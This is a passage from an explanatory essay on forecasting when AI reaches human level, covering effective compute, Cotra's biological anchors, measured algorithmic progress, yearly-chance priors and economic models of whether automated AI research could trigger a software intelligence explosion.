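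These are good reasons to expect gains from better methods, but developers may get those gains before AI reaches human level. Training on scientific writing exposes a language model to the scientific method long before then, and even weak AI systems can exchange data faster than people can talk. The MTAIR team acknowledged that AI might already have made such gains by the time HLMI arrives. Further improvements would then have to come from elsewhere.

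Coordination also mostly improves what many systems can do once they exist. It could speed up research after HLMI, and to some extent before it, but it doesn't remove the work of building a capable individual system. This evidence is therefore more relevant to how fast things change after HLMI than to how hard its software will be to build.

### GPT-3 and the systems that followed

The most striking evidence in 2021 came from GPT-3, which could write a working app from a short description although nobody had built special knowledge of apps into it. The MTAIR team interpreted Yudkowsky's remarks about this as an argument that neural networks gain ability and generality quickly from more computing power or minor changes to their algorithms. If HLMI behaved the same way, improving it would be easy.

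A reader interpreted Yudkowsky differently. Hanson had called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from feeding raw data into the right architecture, because he thought a mind needed a lot of carefully accumulated content. GPT-3 was some evidence that a fairly simple program could learn much of that content. The team agreed, and replied that one way improvements could be easy is if a simple program can learn many skills.

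Later systems have strengthened this part of the case. Erdil reproduces a table from 2016 in which the AI researcher Andrew Ng listed what AI could do. The table does not include answering questions, reading comprehension, generating images, programming or mathematics, all of which were prominent abilities of AI systems by 2025. Developers did not have to create a separate design for each one, which is hard to reconcile with Hanson's view.

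The cost of those gains is harder to judge. Erdil's March 2025 article describes a recent jump in language models' performance at mathematics, which came from letting them compute for longer before answering. The idea is simple, and the software change may have been cheap. But it worked on models that developers had already trained at great expense, and each answer then required more computing. The earlier comparison with GPT-2 suggests that the same idea would have achieved little on a small model.

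Erdil also compared the computing used to train AI systems with the computing a brain does in a human lifetime. At 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, a brain performs 10<sup>24</sup> operations in a billion seconds, or about 30 years. The largest training runs passed that figure around 2023. AI systems still fell short of people at many tasks in early 2025, so he concluded that their algorithms remained worse than the brain's in those areas. This is evidence against human-level software being easy to build, since having that much computing was not enough for developers to find equally good algorithms.

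AI systems have overtaken people in more fields since then, so that argument is weaker in late 2026 than when Erdil made it. It would regain some force if the later gains came mainly from larger training runs. Erdil expected the first human-level systems to make up for inferior algorithms with more computing power. Such systems could arrive soon even if software as efficient as the brain's remained very hard to find.

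Recent AI progress is weaker evidence that improvements are easy if research spending also grew. According to figures in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, annual research spending grew almost fivefold between 2021 and 2025. Suppose the progress of those years had a 90 percent chance of happening if improvements are easy. If they are hard, it might have had a 20 percent chance with flat spending but a 60 percent chance with the actual growth in spending. Accounting for that growth lowers the likelihood ratio in favour of easy improvements from 4.5 to 1.5. Starting from even odds, the probability that improvements are easy is then 60 percent rather than 82 percent.

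These numbers are also invented, but the direction of the correction is clear. Progress since GPT-3 is strong evidence that developers can keep improving AI systems by spending much more on them, but only moderate evidence that the software steps are easy.

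## Forecasts that convert software into computing power or waiting time

A forecaster can try to estimate when human-level AI will arrive without deciding whether the remaining software steps are easy or hard. One approach is to estimate how much computing power today's methods would need, and treat each software improvement as a reduction in that amount. Another is to assign some probability of success to each year, without considering the content of the research.

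### Effective compute

When Luke Muehlhauser reviewed AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, in 2016, he wrote that every adjustment for software difficulty he had seen added to a hardware trend seemed to be "pulled from one's gut." Effective compute replaces the guess with something researchers can try to measure. Epoch AI defines it as

effective compute = training compute × efficiency gain

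Training compute is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model. If a new method produces an equally good model with a third of the operations, the efficiency gain is 3. A developer who still uses 10<sup>25</sup> operations then gets a model that would have taken 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> with the old method.

Suppose human-level AI needs G times as much effective compute as the largest training run so far. If training compute grows by a factor of c each year and efficiency by a factor of a, the gap closes after

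t = ln G / (ln c + ln a) years

Closing a thousandfold gap takes about 3.1 years if compute and efficiency each triple every year, and 6.3 years if efficiency stalls and only compute keeps tripling. The formula includes software only through its rate of improvement, a, so it leaves out what the improvements are and how much work they took.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy is the best-known forecast of this kind. She wanted to predict the arrival of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. OpenAI had just trained GPT-3 with about 10<sup>23</sup> operations, and she asked how many operations it would take to train a transformative system with 2020 methods.

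Nobody could calculate that number directly, so Cotra used the biological estimates, or anchors, that MTAIR later drew on. They range from the computation a human brain does while growing up to the computation in all of animal evolution, about 10<sup>45</sup> operations. The anchors in between are based on training neural networks with about as much computing capacity as a brain, and one with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes. For the brain-sized networks, she also varied how long a system must act before it gets feedback on how well it did, from seconds to years, because training with slower feedback requires more computation.

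Cotra gave each anchor a weight and combined them into one probability distribution. She then assumed that the computing power required would fall each year as algorithms improved, and that the amount available would rise as budgets grew and chips became cheaper. According to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 essay *Biological Anchors*, the result was a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

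The growth rates turned out to matter more than the anchors, which attracted most of the criticism. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that dropping every anchor except the brain-sized network with feedback after hours or days barely changes the forecast. It also cites a 2025 review by John Crox, who compared the growth rates in Cotra's model with Epoch AI's later figures. Cotra had expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but Epoch AI's figures implied 10.7-fold. A gap of twelve orders of magnitude would close in about 22 years at the first rate and about 12 at the second.

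Most of the difference came from software. Cotra had expected efficiency to improve by about 30 percent a year, while Epoch AI's figure was 200 percent. She wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her main source was the AlexNet comparison, which implied that the amount of computing needed was halving about every 16 months. She assumed slower progress, partly because researchers can work directly on a narrow benchmark but not on a transformative system that doesn't exist yet. She also thought such a system might need separate advances in vision, language and movement.

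These reasons for caution were sensible but were still judgements of the kind Muehlhauser had complained about. When Crox put Epoch AI's growth rates into an updated version of the model by the researcher Tom Davidson, which allows for AI speeding up AI research, the forecast moved to 2030. That result depends on the 200 percent figure, which is disputed.

### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

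Later work has mostly tried to confirm or correct the estimate by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024). They studied pre-training, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. They collected data on 231 models from 2012 to 2023, using published results and their own tests. The data included each model's size, how much text it was trained on, and its scores on standard collections of text.

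They began with a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's error, L, from its number of parameters, N, and the amount of training text, D:

L = E + A/N<sup>α</sup> + B/D<sup>β</sup>

E is the error that remains however large the model gets, and the other letters are constants fitted to data. Ho and colleagues then multiply N and D by factors that grow exponentially over time, to represent software getting more from each parameter and each word of text. Training compute is roughly proportional to N × D, so the two growth rates add. For example, if better software doubled the value of each parameter every 24 months and the value of each word every 12, effective compute would double every 8 months.

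In the version Ho and colleagues preferred, better algorithms doubled effective compute every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. Extending that trend from 2014 to 2023 implies that better algorithms were worth about 22,000 times as much computing. Developers increased actual training compute about a millionfold over the same period, so Ho and colleagues attributed slightly under two-thirds of the growth in effective compute to this increase.

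They warned against relying on the 22,000 figure because no pair of models in their data showed a gain even half that large. Their method also can't separate better algorithms from better training text, and it assumes that an improvement gives the same proportional gain on a small model as on a large one.

### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach and colleagues tested that last assumption. Besides comparing the LSTM with the Transformer, they removed individual improvements from a small Transformer and measured how much more computing it needed. Most changes saved less than half the computing. The savings also overlapped, so multiplying the separate gains predicted that a modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM at this size, when the measured figure was 7.9.

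To see whether larger models could account for the rest, Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to the training budgets of 2023. They could explain a gain of about 3,360-fold since 2012:

- The switch from LSTMs to early Transformers contributed a factor of 352.
- A better division of computing between larger models and more text, which researchers worked out in 2022, contributed a factor of 3.7.
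- Everything else contributed a factor of about 2.6.

The first two gains grow with the size of the training run, and together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. Much of what looked like steady progress may therefore have come from two ideas that became more valuable as training runs grew.

The measured rate of progress also depends on which older method researchers choose for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues imagined a series of ever larger models that all use the same modern design. The efficiency gain of these models over an LSTM grows by 63 percent a year, but their gain over an ordinary Transformer stays at a factor of two, so the measured rate of progress is zero.

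Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments used fewer than 10<sup>17</sup> operations, whereas the budgets of interest are about 100,000 times larger or more. Extrapolating that far means a small error in the slope would greatly change the factor of 352. But even a roughly correct slope is a problem for a forecast that treats compute and efficiency as independent.

Suppose that efficiency has tripled each year only because compute has tripled. If compute growth then slows to 1.5-fold a year, efficiency growth slows to the same rate, and a thousandfold gap takes 8.5 years to close. If efficiency kept tripling regardless of compute, the gap would close in 4.6 years. MTAIR extrapolates algorithmic progress from growth in computing power if hardware is its main driver, and over time if not.

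### Gains from better data

Better training text may explain much of the remaining progress. Beren Millidge made this case in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), contrasting Llama 2, which was trained mostly on lightly filtered web pages, with Qwen3, which was also trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and test questions. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) describes a small-scale experiment that separates the effect of training text from that of model design. One part updated the design from GPT-2 to the more recent OLMo-2, and the other updated the text from a 2019 collection to a carefully filtered 2025 one.

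The text accounted for most of the improvement, though Patel and Han call it naive to conclude that work on models was therefore much less important. Their result is compatible with that of Gundlach and colleagues, because the experiment began with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer and so came after the largest change in design.

Some data improvements don't help developers build a system more capable than the best existing one. In distillation, a smaller model learns from a larger one's outputs. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and used 3 percent as much computing for training. This apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency was possible only because someone had already trained the larger model.

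The table compares several estimates of how much efficiency improves each year.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly gain |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra's forecast | Training a transformative system | 1.3-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Pre-training of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7-fold (1.8 to 6.3) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Changes they could account for, 2012–2023 | 2.1-fold |
| Epoch AI's best guess | All training, including later stages | 10-fold (2 to 50) |

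The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold, taken from a 2024 study. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) notes that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. Even estimates that agree can be misleading. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three that imply halving times of 8, 6 and 7½ months, but two are for the cost of training a model and the third is for the cost of running one.

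This matters more when the remaining gap is larger. If training compute triples every year, Epoch AI's range of 2 to 50 times a year closes a thousandfold gap in 1.4 to 3.9 years, and a gap of twelve orders of magnitude in 5.5 to 15 years. None of these rates includes the cost of the software. Epoch AI reports that leading developers spend billions of dollars on data, and this spending appears in a forecast based on effective compute only as faster progress.

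### If the methods change

Yudkowsky objected to the whole approach in a 2021 essay. He argued that a new method would use computing power differently, so an estimate of what 2020's methods need is irrelevant to whichever method first succeeds. He thought Moravec had made the same mistake by assuming that a given amount of hardware would produce a given amount of intelligence. Yudkowsky also mostly suspected that the GPT design, trained as it was in 2020, would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3, however much computing power developers gave it.

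If he was right, the efficiency gain from the missing idea has no finite value, because no amount of computing would let the old method match a human-level system, even though a new method might match GPT-3 with a third of the computing. One participant in the debate that followed asked what a requirement in "2020 operations" could mean in that case. Another replied that each method improves with more computing only over a certain range, and that new methods extend the range. On this view, a forecaster can still extrapolate the trend if researchers keep finding new methods at a steady pace. The first participant saw no reason for such a trend to continue across very different methods.

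Cotra had anticipated part of this objection. She argued that by the time developers can afford to build transformative AI with existing methods, someone will probably have built it that way or in a cheaper way. A new method would make her forecast too late, but the forecast would still be useful as a rough upper limit on the arrival date. Yudkowsky answered that it is an upper limit only if the existing methods would work at all.

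Their disagreement is therefore mainly about whether existing methods lack an essential idea. The evidence so far favours Cotra. Astral Codex Ten found no change by early 2026 large enough to make her way of measuring progress useless. The nearest candidate was letting models compute for longer before answering, which developers added to existing systems around 2024. Large neural networks have also improved far beyond the point where Yudkowsky expected them to stall. But developers changed their training methods along the way, so nobody has tested his prediction about the exact methods of 2020.

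Yudkowsky was closer than Cotra on the timing. He expected AI before her median date, because he thought either deep learning would succeed quickly or researchers would find something better before the 2050s. So a forecast can be wrong about whether a new idea is needed and still be roughly right about when AI will arrive.

### A yearly chance of success

Davidson's earlier work on semi-informative priors starts from how often comparable projects have succeeded, then adjusts for how long AI researchers have tried without success. It does not estimate computing needs. The method is "semi-informative" because it deliberately leaves out what those researchers have learned. The MTAIR team planned to use a simplified version.

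The mathematics comes from Laplace's rule of succession. If something has failed every time in Y attempts, and you know nothing else about it, the rule gives the next attempt a 1/(Y + 2) chance. This is the answer you would get if you had also seen one success and one failure before the attempts began. That is too optimistic for a hard research problem, because it gives the first attempt an even chance. MTAIR replaces the 2 with a larger number, m:

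P = 1/(Y + m)

P is the chance of success this year, and Y is the number of years since the effort began. To choose m, the team looked at ambitious scientific projects, and illustrated the approach with three of them. Nuclear energy needed about 8 years of serious work, the internet needed about 30, and researchers had pursued a cure for cancer for 50 years without success. Together, these projects had two successes in 88 years, or 2.3 percent a year, which suggests a typical wait of 44 years.

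The value of m should make success within those 44 years as likely as not. The chance of failure in any one year is

1 − 1/(Y + m) = (Y + m − 1)/(Y + m)

When these fractions are multiplied together for years 1 to n, nearly everything cancels, and the chance of failing every time is m/(m + n). This equals one half when n = m, so m is 44. If AI research began in 1956, Y was 66 in 2022, and

P = 1/(66 + 44) = 0.9 percent

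Continuing the formula gives about a 21 percent chance of success between 2022 and 2050.

The choice of comparison projects matters less than the starting date, because the 66 years of failure already make up more than half of the denominator. Adding a fourth project that had failed for 70 years would lower the 2022 figure only to 0.7 percent. If serious work began in 2012, with AlexNet, the chance in 2022 doubles to 1.9 percent.

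MTAIR's other comparison is with events that transformed all human work. The team counted two, the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. The economy doubled about six times before the first and eight times between the two, which implies roughly a 14 percent chance of such an event per doubling. If the economy grows 3 percent a year, the chance is about 0.7 percent a year, so m is 143. Counting from 1840, by which time the Industrial Revolution had ended, gives a 0.3 percent chance for 2022.

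The method leaves out what researchers have learned, so it counts a year of rapid progress short of human level as just another failure. For 2026 the first version gives 0.88 percent, slightly less than for 2022, even though AI systems improved greatly in between. The team proposed an alternative that counts doublings of computing power instead of years, so there would be no further attempts if computing power stopped growing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts growth in training compute for the largest models at about fivefold a year, which is 2.3 doublings, so each year would count as more than two attempts.

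Both versions allow for missing ideas, since a long record of failure lowers the chance of success whatever caused the failures. But they combine every obstacle into a single number, so a field that needs one more insight gets the same forecast as a field that needs a hundred if they began at the same time.

### Counting paths and breakthroughs

Some of MTAIR's other estimates are based on counting ideas. The team's 9 percent yearly chance of a new path to HLMI implies about an 86 percent chance of at least one in 20 years. They thought dividing up the field differently would change their count of six paths by at most about a factor of two. The 20-year chance would be 61 percent with three paths and 98 percent with twelve.

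This estimate assumes that new paths appear at random and at a constant average rate, which the team called questionable. It also measures how often people propose an approach, not how often one succeeds. None of the six had produced HLMI by 2021, so the count doesn't show how long a proposal takes to work, and the suggested 20-year delay is a guess.

A forecaster could also turn the classes in *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* ("few", "intermediate" and "huge number" of remaining breakthroughs) into waiting times. The team's rough history of AI has about 30 breakthroughs in 65 years, each the size of the Transformer or the convolutional network (a design for recognising images). At that pace, the 10 to 100 breakthroughs in the "intermediate" class would take 22 to 217 years, and the zero to nine in the "few" class would take up to about 20 years.

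The range is wide mainly because the number of breakthroughs needed is unknown. If breakthroughs arrive at random at a steady average rate, the standard deviation of the wait is as large as its average for one breakthrough, but only about a third of its average for ten. A long list of missing ideas would therefore make the wait more predictable relative to its length, provided the list was complete. The steady rate is also doubtful, because far more people work on AI now than in 1956.

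### Multiplying the steps

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) estimated the probability of software progress directly, giving a 60 percent chance that someone invents the necessary algorithms by 2043. If that happens, they gave a 40 percent chance that someone also finds a way for AI systems to learn faster than people do.

These were two of ten steps. The others included running the system for less than $25 an hour (16 percent), building cheap and capable robots (60 percent), producing enough chips and electricity (46 percent), and avoiding delays from regulation, war, pandemics and economic depression. Multiplying all ten probabilities gives 0.4 percent. The two software steps alone give 24 percent, so most of the pessimism comes from the other eight. The target is much stricter than HLMI, because it includes physical work and requires AI to be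 cheap and widely used.

The usual objection is that any long list of steps produces a low probability. Ten steps with an 80 percent chance each have an 11 percent chance of all succeeding. The multiplication is valid if each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, but people find such probabilities hard to estimate. For example, if someone has invented human-level algorithms, AI systems could help design robots and cheaper chips, which makes the later steps more likely. If two steps each have a 50 percent chance and always succeed or fail together, the chance of both is 50 percent, not 25. A list can also leave out alternative routes that avoid a step.

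Allyn-Feuer and Sanders raised these objections themselves and thought they had avoided both mistakes. They described the steps generally enough to include any kind of algorithm, and they raised their estimates for chips and power stations to reflect a world close to achieving human-level AI. They also lowered some estimates to reflect such a world, since they expected human-level AI to make war and regulation more likely.

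Their answer about alternative routes is convincing for the algorithms step, which covers every possible method. It is harder to judge whether they raised the later probabilities enough, because nobody has seen a world in which the first step succeeded. The 60 percent is not based on a calculation either. Their stated reason is that although no one knows how to build such algorithms, progress is promising and effort is accelerating. The remaining 40 percent could reflect any number of missing ideas.

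## Measuring how research effort turns into better software

A forecaster can replace the label "easy" or "hard" with a measurement of how much research past software improvements took. The usual tool is an equation that the economist Chad Jones introduced in 1995 to describe productivity across a whole economy. Applied to software, it is

growth rate of software = θ × labour<sup>λ</sup> × software<sup>−β</sup>

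"Software" here means efficiency, which doubles when a new program does the same job with half the computation. The growth rate is the proportional gain in efficiency per year. Labour is the amount of research under way, often measured by the number of researchers, and θ (theta) is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ (lambda) describes how much a larger workforce helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If it is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they duplicate one another's work or wait for one another's results. The exponent β (beta) describes how quickly ideas become harder to find. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that the same researchers can achieve.

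Economists call the ratio λ/β the returns to research effort, or r. It is roughly the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total research done so far doubles.

### The cost of ten doublings

When λ is 1, the total research needed to reach a given level of efficiency is proportional to

software<sup>β</sup> = software<sup>1/r</sup>

Ten doublings multiply efficiency by 1,024. The table shows how much total research must grow to achieve this, and how long that would take if total research doubled every three years.

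| r | Total research rises | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32-fold | 15 years |
| 1 | 1,024-fold | 30 years |
| 0.5 | about a millionfold | 60 years |

If a field had used 10,000 researcher-years so far, ten more doublings would bring the total to 320,000 researcher-years with an r of 2, and to about 10 billion with an r of 0.5.

When λ is 1, each doubling takes 2<sup>1/r</sup> times as much research as the one before. The value of r therefore gives the rate of increase that MTAIR's definition of strongly increasing difficulty leaves out.

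However, r alone does not determine how much research effort the next improvement will take, which is what MTAIR's difficulty node concerns. That effort also depends on θ and on how far the software has already advanced. Two fields could have the same r even if a doubling took ten people in one and ten thousand in the other. Forecasting the effort needed to reach human-level software also requires knowing how many doublings away it is from today's systems, which the equation does not supply.

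### Why 1 is the dividing line

While people do the research, a growing workforce can keep efficiency rising at a steady rate even if r is well below 1, so r = 1 is not a threshold. When r is below 1, the workforce has to grow faster than efficiency does.

That changes if AI systems take over all the research. Suppose each doubling of efficiency lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers. Labour is then proportional to software, and the equation becomes

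growth rate of software = constant × software<sup>λ−β</sup>

The exponent λ − β is positive if r is above 1, so growth speeds up, and negative if r is below 1, so growth slows down. When r is exactly 1, each doubling takes twice as much work as the last and growth stays steady.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives examples in which the first doubling after full automation takes a month. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19, 12 and 7.6 days. If r is 0.7, they take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Even in the slower case, software becomes about 30 times as efficient in a little under a year, so an r below 1 would not rule out a burst of progress.

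### Estimates from chess, vision and language

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of research input. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, tested this shortcut on the chess program Stockfish. They converted its gains in Elo rating into equivalent gains in efficiency and used the number of tests its developers ran each day as the research input. Efficiency grew 55 percent a year and testing grew 23 percent, which gives an r of 2.4.

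The shortcut is reliable only when both quantities have settled into steady exponential growth. Stockfish's efficiency grew unevenly and jumped in 2020, when its developers added a small neural network. Fitting 255 measurements with a statistical model that allowed for random changes and sudden jumps gave an r of 0.83 (standard error 0.15). The choice of method therefore changed the estimate of r by a factor of about three and moved it across the dividing line.

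Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho had only an average rate of improvement and a count of published researchers for each of four other fields.

| Field | Efficiency doubled every | r | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision, 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
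| Linear programming, 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, and the figure measures how much practice it needs. SAT solvers look for a combination of true and false values that satisfies a set of logical conditions. Linear programming finds the best plan within fixed limits, such as a factory's capacity.

Erdil and colleagues used a Bayesian method because they had so little data. They started with a very broad distribution for r, with 90 percent of its weight between 0.03 and 37, and updated it on the single trend from each field. The resulting intervals are much narrower, but they depend on the growth equation being correct, and one data point is not enough to test that. The trend can also be rough. The two-year figure for SAT solvers, for example, combines the traditional two-year doubling time for hardware with another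 paper's conclusion that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) extended this method to language models. Its central estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models lie between 1.2 and 1.9. The estimate for language models is the highest, with a 90 percent interval of 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for the other two fields run from 0.73 to 2.09 and from 0.38 to 2.71, so both include values above and below 1.

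*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* uses the averages of these estimates, a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01, to calculate how fast progress could accelerate. Each doubling of efficiency would take about 76 percent as long as the one before. If the first took 4.5 months, progress would become ten times faster in about a year and a half, provided r stayed the same and nothing else held research back.

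A λ of 1.40 is hard to believe, because it implies that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill acknowledge this problem but hope the data can be used to estimate the ratio r, even though they cannot be used to estimate λ and β separately. But the year-and-a-half figure depends on the difference between λ and β as well as their ratio. If λ were 0.70 and β 0.505, r would be the same, but each doubling would take 87 percent as long as the last, so the acceleration would be slower.

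### Forethought's adjustments

Using the same kind of evidence, Forethought guessed in a March 2025 report that r was between about 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if the amount of hardware stops growing. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) starts from the computer vision estimate and applies a series of adjustments.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
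| Computer vision estimate | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes systems more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve systems after pre-training | 4 |
| Computing for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger machines that suit new methods | 1.7 |
| Further gains become harder by 2030 | 1.2 |

Some of these steps are based on data. For example, Forethought lowered r from 3 to 1.7 by comparing two estimates of progress in image recognition. OpenAI's AlexNet comparison, which held accuracy fixed, gave a doubling time of 16 months, while the estimate that the chain started from gave 9 months. Multiplying 3 by 9/16 gives 1.7. Other steps, including the increase for improvements after pre-training, are mostly judgement.

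Forethought gave the final figure a range from 0.4 to 3.6 and put the chance that progress would accelerate at about 60 percent. That probability follows directly from the range, because a distribution that gives equal weight to equal proportional changes within it has 58 percent of its weight above 1. Widening or shifting the range would change the probability, so it summarises Forethought's judgement about the evidence and is not a separate finding.

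The full model adds an immediate speed-up when AI takes over the research, with a median of eightfold, and a limit on how efficient software can become. It gives about a 60 percent chance that software improvements alone would produce three years' worth of recent AI progress within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that they would produce ten years' worth. Forethought warns that these results depend heavily on guesswork, particularly about the limit, which it puts between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude above the efficiency of software when AI first fully automates the research.

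### What counts as research input

All these estimates depend on a count of the research that produced the improvement, but useful ideas often come from outside the field. Ho and Whitfill point out, for example, that the Transformer's residual connections, which let information skip layers of a neural network, drew heavily on work in computer vision. A count of language researchers therefore leaves out some of the people who made the Transformer possible, while adding every vision researcher would include many whose work had no effect on language models.

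The size of the group counted matters because new specialities grow faster than established ones. Suppose efficiency and the number of specialists both double five times, while the wider field that supplied some of their ideas grows half as fast, doubling two and a half times. The estimate of r is 1 if we count only the specialists and 2 if we count the wider field.

Economists have had the same problem with older technologies. Bloom and colleagues, whose work on research productivity supplies much of the data in this area, wanted to include the falling price of artificial light in their study. They left it out because the improvement depended on electric generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs, among other things, and they could not tell which research to count.

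Spending is also hard to use as a measure of research effort. If a company doubles its research budget, part of the money may go on higher salaries, and the new recruits may be less productive than the existing staff. Dividing spending by average wages corrects for the higher salaries but not for the lower productivity.

Ho and Whitfill also counted the input at a single company, OpenAI. They estimated that its spending on computing grew about 3.7-fold a year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, while its staff grew about 2.3-fold and the efficiency of language models about threefold. They gave computing two-thirds of the weight, so the combined input grew about 3.2-fold a year, which implies an r of about 0.96. This count leaves out academic research, which probably grew more slowly than OpenAI's, so including it would raise the estimate.

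### Computing for experiments

The OpenAI estimate treats computing as a research input because researchers need it to test their ideas. In most of the other estimates, computing grew along with the number of researchers, so some of the progress attributed to labour may have come from larger and more numerous experiments. The correction for this depends on how well extra labour can make up for a shortage of computing.

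Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can replace the other, as when a restaurant washes dishes by hand instead of buying a machine. They are complements if each is little use without the other, like buses and bus drivers. AI researchers might replace some computing by designing experiments more carefully and stopping unpromising ones early. But if every good idea eventually needs a large test, extra researchers will have to wait for computers.

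Ho and Whitfill consider a middle case, in which

effective research = labour<sup>1/3</sup> × computing<sup>2/3</sup>

The exponents are based on OpenAI's 2024 budget of $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research computing. Computing's share is 59 percent, or about 75 percent after adjustments such as counting only research staff and including their company stock. In this formula, doubling labour alone increases effective research by only 26 percent. If AI multiplies the workforce while computing stays fixed, r falls to a third of its original value, so the estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.63, all below the dividing line.

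To correct for the same problem, Forethought cut r by only a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it had cut r by two-thirds, the next step in its chain would have brought r to 0.75 instead of 1.7. Much of the disagreement over whether software could improve explosively by itself therefore comes from the size of this correction.

The correction matters less for estimating how hard it will be to reach human-level AI. As long as people do most of the research and the supply of computers keeps growing, the uncorrected r is the better guide to how fast software will improve. The corrected value applies when AI labour grows much faster than the supply of computers.

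### Opposite results from four AI companies

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure how easily labour and computing can replace each other. They collected 27 observations, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek, between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are close substitutes, companies should have bought far more computing per employee as a result.

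The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures this response as the percentage by which computing per employee rises when wages rise 1 percent relative to the price of computing. Computing and labor are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1.

In the first version of Whitfill and Wu's model, the research input was the total amount of computing. They found a σ of 2.58, which makes labour and computing strong substitutes. Under this version, an explosion driven by software alone is possible if r is above 1.

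The second version counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grew, each such experiment became more expensive, even though each calculation became cheaper. The companies nevertheless spent a growing share of their money on computing, as they would if researchers could not do without large experiments. This version's estimate of σ was −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments. Software could then improve explosively only if ideas became easier to find as it advanced, which Whitfill and Wu think is fairly implausible.

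The data do not show which of the two versions is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This fixed ratio keeps the number of near-frontier experiments constant in the data, and they warn that this could make the second version's result badly wrong. The first version uses somewhat better data but does not account for the possibility that larger models need larger experiments.

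Better algorithms do not remove the bottleneck in the second version. They reduce the computing a given experiment needs, but they also let the company train a larger model with the same computing, so the next full-sized experiment needs as much as before. Reliable small experiments would help more. Forethought notes that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from training runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing. If small tests were always that informative, the company could run a thousand of them with the computing needed for one full-sized experiment. Developers would still have to keep improving their predictions to avoid meeting the bottleneck again later.

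Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* reports that the algorithms that help most at large scale also take the most computing to find and test. The comparison between the LSTM and the Transformer fits this pattern, since the Transformer's advantage was much smaller in small models.

Software progress can speed up greatly even if labour and computing are complements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* considers a mild case, equivalent to a σ of 0.83, in which an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. This limit is very sensitive to σ. If labour and computing have equal weight in the same formula, progress can become at most 32 times as fast when σ is 0.83, but only twice as fast when σ is 0.5.

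Ho and Whitfill think experiments on AI research itself are now the best way to settle such questions. For example, someone could randomly assign researchers different computing budgets and compare how much their software improved. Testing whether small-scale results hold for the largest models would be harder, because only a few companies can afford to run experiments at that scale.

### Tasks and training runs that hold research back

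The growth equation also assumes that AI can do every part of the research. If AI did 90 percent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their usual speed, research would be at most ten times as fast. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. But the latest systems failed some debugging tasks that experienced researchers could complete.

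*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a theoretical result that progress could still become explosive if both software and hardware research were automated quickly enough. The result shows only that this is possible in principle, because nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much they would slow research.

Some research also needs information from outside the computer. A program can quickly check thousands of mathematical answers or pieces of code, which gives an AI system plenty to learn from. In biology, an improvement may depend on laboratory results that take weeks and are difficult to interpret. Software for AI research might therefore improve much faster than software for many of the other jobs HLMI must be able to do.

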